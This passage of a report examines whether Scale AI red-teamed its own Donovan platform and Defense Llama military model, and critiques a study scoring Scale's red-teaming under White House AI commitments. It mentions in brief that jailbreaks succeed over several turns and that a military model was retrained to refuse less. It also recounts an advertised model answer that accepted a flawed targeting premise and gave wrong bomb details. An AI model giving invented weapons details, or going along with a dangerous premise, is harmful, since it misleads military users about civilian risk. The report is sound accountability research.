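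Those last figures are less reassuring than they look, because each prompt was a single message and SEAL's own research in 2024 found that most successful jailbreaks took several. Oathout and colleagues recommend a harder test, in which the model works as a coding agent and experts judge what it builds. They say Scale does this work for AI developers, businesses and government clients.

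## Has Scale AI red-teamed its own systems?

Scale has published very little about red-teaming its own systems. The two most relevant systems here are Donovan, which is built for military and intelligence users, and Defense Llama, a military language model that runs inside Donovan.

### Donovan and Defense Llama

Donovan is a platform that lets government users connect their documents and databases, pick a language model, and build AI agents that search intelligence or draft reports. According to the product page, Scale AI's *Donovan*, the models can come from other developers, and the platform works on classified networks. Scale's military business is growing. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave the company a $500 million contract to help it sift data and make decisions, five times the value of a deal from the previous September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500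 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

On 4 November 2024, Scale announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. Only users in controlled government environments can access it.

One aim was to make the model refuse less often. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, then Scale's head of federal delivery, said that ordinary models had declined to answer officials' questions about war planning, even on secure networks, and that an officer who is told to seek a diplomatic solution will "slam the laptop closed". In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. A commercial model declined to answer, while Defense Llama answered at length.

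Fewer refusals make sense for trained military planners. But this kind of retraining deliberately weakens a model's safeguards, so Meta's tests of Llama 3 can't show how Defense Llama behaves. A red team could check, for example, whether it still objects to an unlawful attack or invents details about weapons.

Neither DefenseScoop nor Scale AI's announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), describes any red-teaming of the model. The announcement promises "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses" but gives no test results. Tadross said the model grew partly out of test and evaluation work with military commands and the Marine Corps's School of Advanced Warfighting. Scale had therefore tried language models with military users, but his account doesn't mention anyone deliberately trying to make Defense Llama fail.

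### The advertised answer about bombs

Scale's website illustrated Defense Llama with a question about which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with minimal collateral damage. The model's answer suggested three bombs weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds.

Munitions and targeting experts told The Intercept (2024) that the answer was useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in it, including a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the US does not have. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that the model "completely fails" to pick the right weapon for limiting civilian deaths. The experts also objected to the question, because nobody can sensibly choose a bomb knowing only that the building is concrete. A trained person would have pointed this out, but the model in the advertisement accepted the premise.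 Participants at DEF CON had exploited the same weakness in ordinary chatbots.

Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the image was only meant to show that a customised model can answer military questions. She called it "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the deployed model. Scale then added the caption "for demo purposes only".

Horniak is right that an advertisement is not a test. When DefenseScoop saw the real model answer a similar question, the answer included target hardness, distance from civilian facilities and other factors that the advertisement left out. The image is therefore weak evidence about the model's quality, though it does suggest that no munitions expert checked the advertisement. Scale's published reply cited no test of the real model that might have settled the question of its quality.

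### How Wang and colleagues scored the signatories

The most thorough outside check on Scale's conduct is a study that Wang and colleagues released in August 2025 and published in conference proceedings that October. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the White House text. They scored all 16 signatories on each one, making 480 decisions in total.

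They relied on what the companies had disclosed about themselves by 31 December 2024, and ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They read each company's main documents first, then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for anything relevant since the start of 2023. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator required.

When an indicator concerned a particular product, Wang and colleagues assessed the company's flagship model. For companies that generally do not build models, they assessed a system instead, which for Scale was Donovan.

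Two of the four authors scored every item independently, initially agreeing on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), and the whole group discussed any disagreement. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. A difference of one or two points between companies therefore means little, and the reasons behind the points are more informative than the totals.

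### One point out of three for red-teaming

Three of the 30 indicators deal with red-teaming. Scale failed those for internal red-teaming and coverage of risks, and passed the one for external red-teaming.

To get credit for internal red-teaming, a company had to describe testing by its own staff that covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security. Wang and colleagues found no description of internal red-teaming "for Donovan or other models built by Scale AI". They acknowledged that Scale red-teams other developers' models before release, but gave no credit for it.

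The test for risk coverage was harder because a company's red-teaming had to address every risk area in the pledge, and only Anthropic and OpenAI passed. Wang and colleagues considered two pieces of Scale's work, its red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and rejected both.

Wang and colleagues do not give their reasons, but their other decisions make them fairly clear. OpenAI earned its point for coverage largely because outsiders had red-teamed its o1 model. The credit went to the company whose model was tested, so by the same rule Scale's work on GPT-4 would count for OpenAI. WMDP tests a model's knowledge rather than its safeguards, and it covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, not tool use, self-copying or societal risks. Wang and colleagues did credit WMDP as AI safety research, under a different commitment.

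Scale received a pass for external red-teaming because it "participated in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge", the DEF CON contest. This decision is hard to defend. The criterion requires a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming and a description of what the outside team did. It is based on a passage of the pledge that refers to independent experts and to a company's major releases of new models. The contest was a structured exercise, but none of the models in it was Scale's.

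The same passage of the pledge includes a promise to advance research on red-teaming, and running the platform arguably helped Scale keep it. However, Wang and colleagues' red-teaming criterion does not mention research, which they score separately. If they had treated the contest as they treated GPT-4, they would have credited only the developers whose models people attacked, and Scale would have scored zero out of three for red-teaming.

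### The overall score

Scale earned 11 of the 30 points, or 36.7%, according to both the main text and the detailed table of Scale's results, below the average of 52.3%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI had the same score as Scale in the main text, and only Apple scored lower, with 13.3%.

A figure in the same study puts Scale at 40% because it includes a twelfth point, for sharing safety information with other companies. The detailed table leaves out this point because Scale's partnerships with other companies are mainly commercial. Wang and colleagues probably intended the table's score of 36.7%, since only the table gives a reason. Without the DEF CON point, that score would fall to 10 out of 30, or 33.3%.

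Even 11 points somewhat overstates Scale's performance. Four of them were for labelling AI-generated sound and images, and Scale received them automatically because its flagship system produces neither. On the other 26 indicators it earned seven points, or 27%.

The results for public reporting follow the same pattern as those for red-teaming. Scale got credit for describing Donovan's capabilities, intended uses and forbidden uses. It lost points for publishing nothing on Donovan's limitations, safety evaluations, societal risks or adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues noted that Scale had done or written about such work for other companies' models in several of these areas.

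### Scale and the other September signatories

The red-teaming scores of the September signatories show how much depended on the DEF CON contest:

| Company | Points out of 3 | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2 | An internal red team, and a model at DEF CON |
| Cohere | 1 | A model at DEF CON |
| Stability AI | 1 | A model at DEF CON; other red-teaming not identified as internal or external |
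| Scale AI | 1 | Participation in the DEF CON contest |
| Adobe | 0 | Internal red-teaming of its Firefly image model, with unclear coverage of risks |
| IBM | 0 | Testing by staff volunteers and an outside company, with too little detail |
| Salesforce | 0 | 19 internal and two external exercises, with too little detail |
| Palantir | 0 | No relevant evidence |

Scale scored one and Salesforce scored zero, even though Salesforce reported 21 red-teaming exercises and Scale described none on its own systems. Scale's higher score is therefore no evidence that it did more red-teaming. IBM also scored zero, although it had published red-teaming results for its Granite models, which earned it a point under public reporting.

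Even Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, which did supply models, only partly merit the DEF CON point, because most participants were members of the public rather than the independent experts the pledge describes.

Palantir is the closest comparison, since it too sells AI software to the military, and Wang and colleagues also judged it on a platform rather than a model. They found no red-teaming at Palantir. Without the DEF CON point, Scale would have had the same red-teaming score as Palantir.

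### Is the scoring fair to Scale?

Wang and colleagues point out that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires disclosure, so a company may have kept the others without leaving public evidence. A zero for internal red-teaming means that they found no adequate proof of it, not that Scale failed to do the work.

The objection is especially strong for Scale because Donovan runs on classified networks, where the Pentagon may have tested it and kept the results secret. Publishing a successful attack on a military system could also help an adversary. But without publishing such details, Scale could still state whether its staff red-team Donovan before major updates, which risks they cover and whether outsiders take part. Wang and colleagues similarly think all the signatories could disclose more without harming their security or business interests.

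Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the silence. Scale AI advertises thousands of trained red-teamers on a page selling its testing service. SEAL's researchers also broke the defences of a small Llama 3 model in their 2024 jailbreak study, so Scale employed people who knew how to attack the model family behind Defense Llama.

The pledge, and therefore the scoring, also arguably suits a developer better than a supplier. Wang and colleagues again agree, and so want future commitments to be better tailored, but their allowances for suppliers are uneven. In the detailed table, Palantir gets three automatic points for protecting model weights, on the grounds that it is not a frontier developer, but Scale gets none. With those points, Scale's total would rise to 14 out of 30, or 47%. Scale had trained Defense Llama and so had weights to protect, which may justify the difference, but Wang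 and colleagues do not explain it.

A scheme designed for suppliers would probably rate Scale more highly, because it would give credit for testing other companies' models. The gap over Defense Llama would still count against Scale, which did a developer's job on that model by choosing the training data, reducing the refusals and delivering it to military users.

Scale could also have explained how it understood its obligations. Wang and colleagues list eight signatories that had discussed their conduct in relation to the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Scale is not on the list, but Salesforce is the only September signatory that is, so Scale's silence was typical of its group. They recommend Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of the company's voluntary commitments with the actions it has taken on them.

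Scale AI's *Responsible AI with Scale Evaluation for the Public Sector*, a June 2024 post, is the nearest thing from the company to an account of red-teaming its own systems. It lists five examples of Scale's commitment to AI safety beyond its work for customers: a government pledge on secure software, membership of the US AISI consortium, the DEF CON platform, SEAL and WMDP. None is a test of Donovan, although the post is aimed at government agencies, which are Donovan's customers.

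### Disclosures since the end of 2024

The study's evidence is almost two years old, and Scale may have filled the gap since then. A limited search in December 2026 found no published red-team results for Donovan or Defense Llama, and no later outside assessment that scores Scale against the pledge. The Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, had planned to report on all the signatories' progress in February 2025, but it is unclear whether it assessed Scale.

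As of November 2026, Donovan's product page lists "Guardrails & Redteaming" among the platform's building blocks. This could mean that Scale red-teams Donovan, or that customers get tools for red-teaming the agents they build. Scale also shows a sample screen that compares two models on factual accuracy, invented answers, recall and speed. These measure quality, and a model could do well on all of them and still be easy to misuse. The numbers may also be only illustrative, as Scale said its bomb advertisement was.
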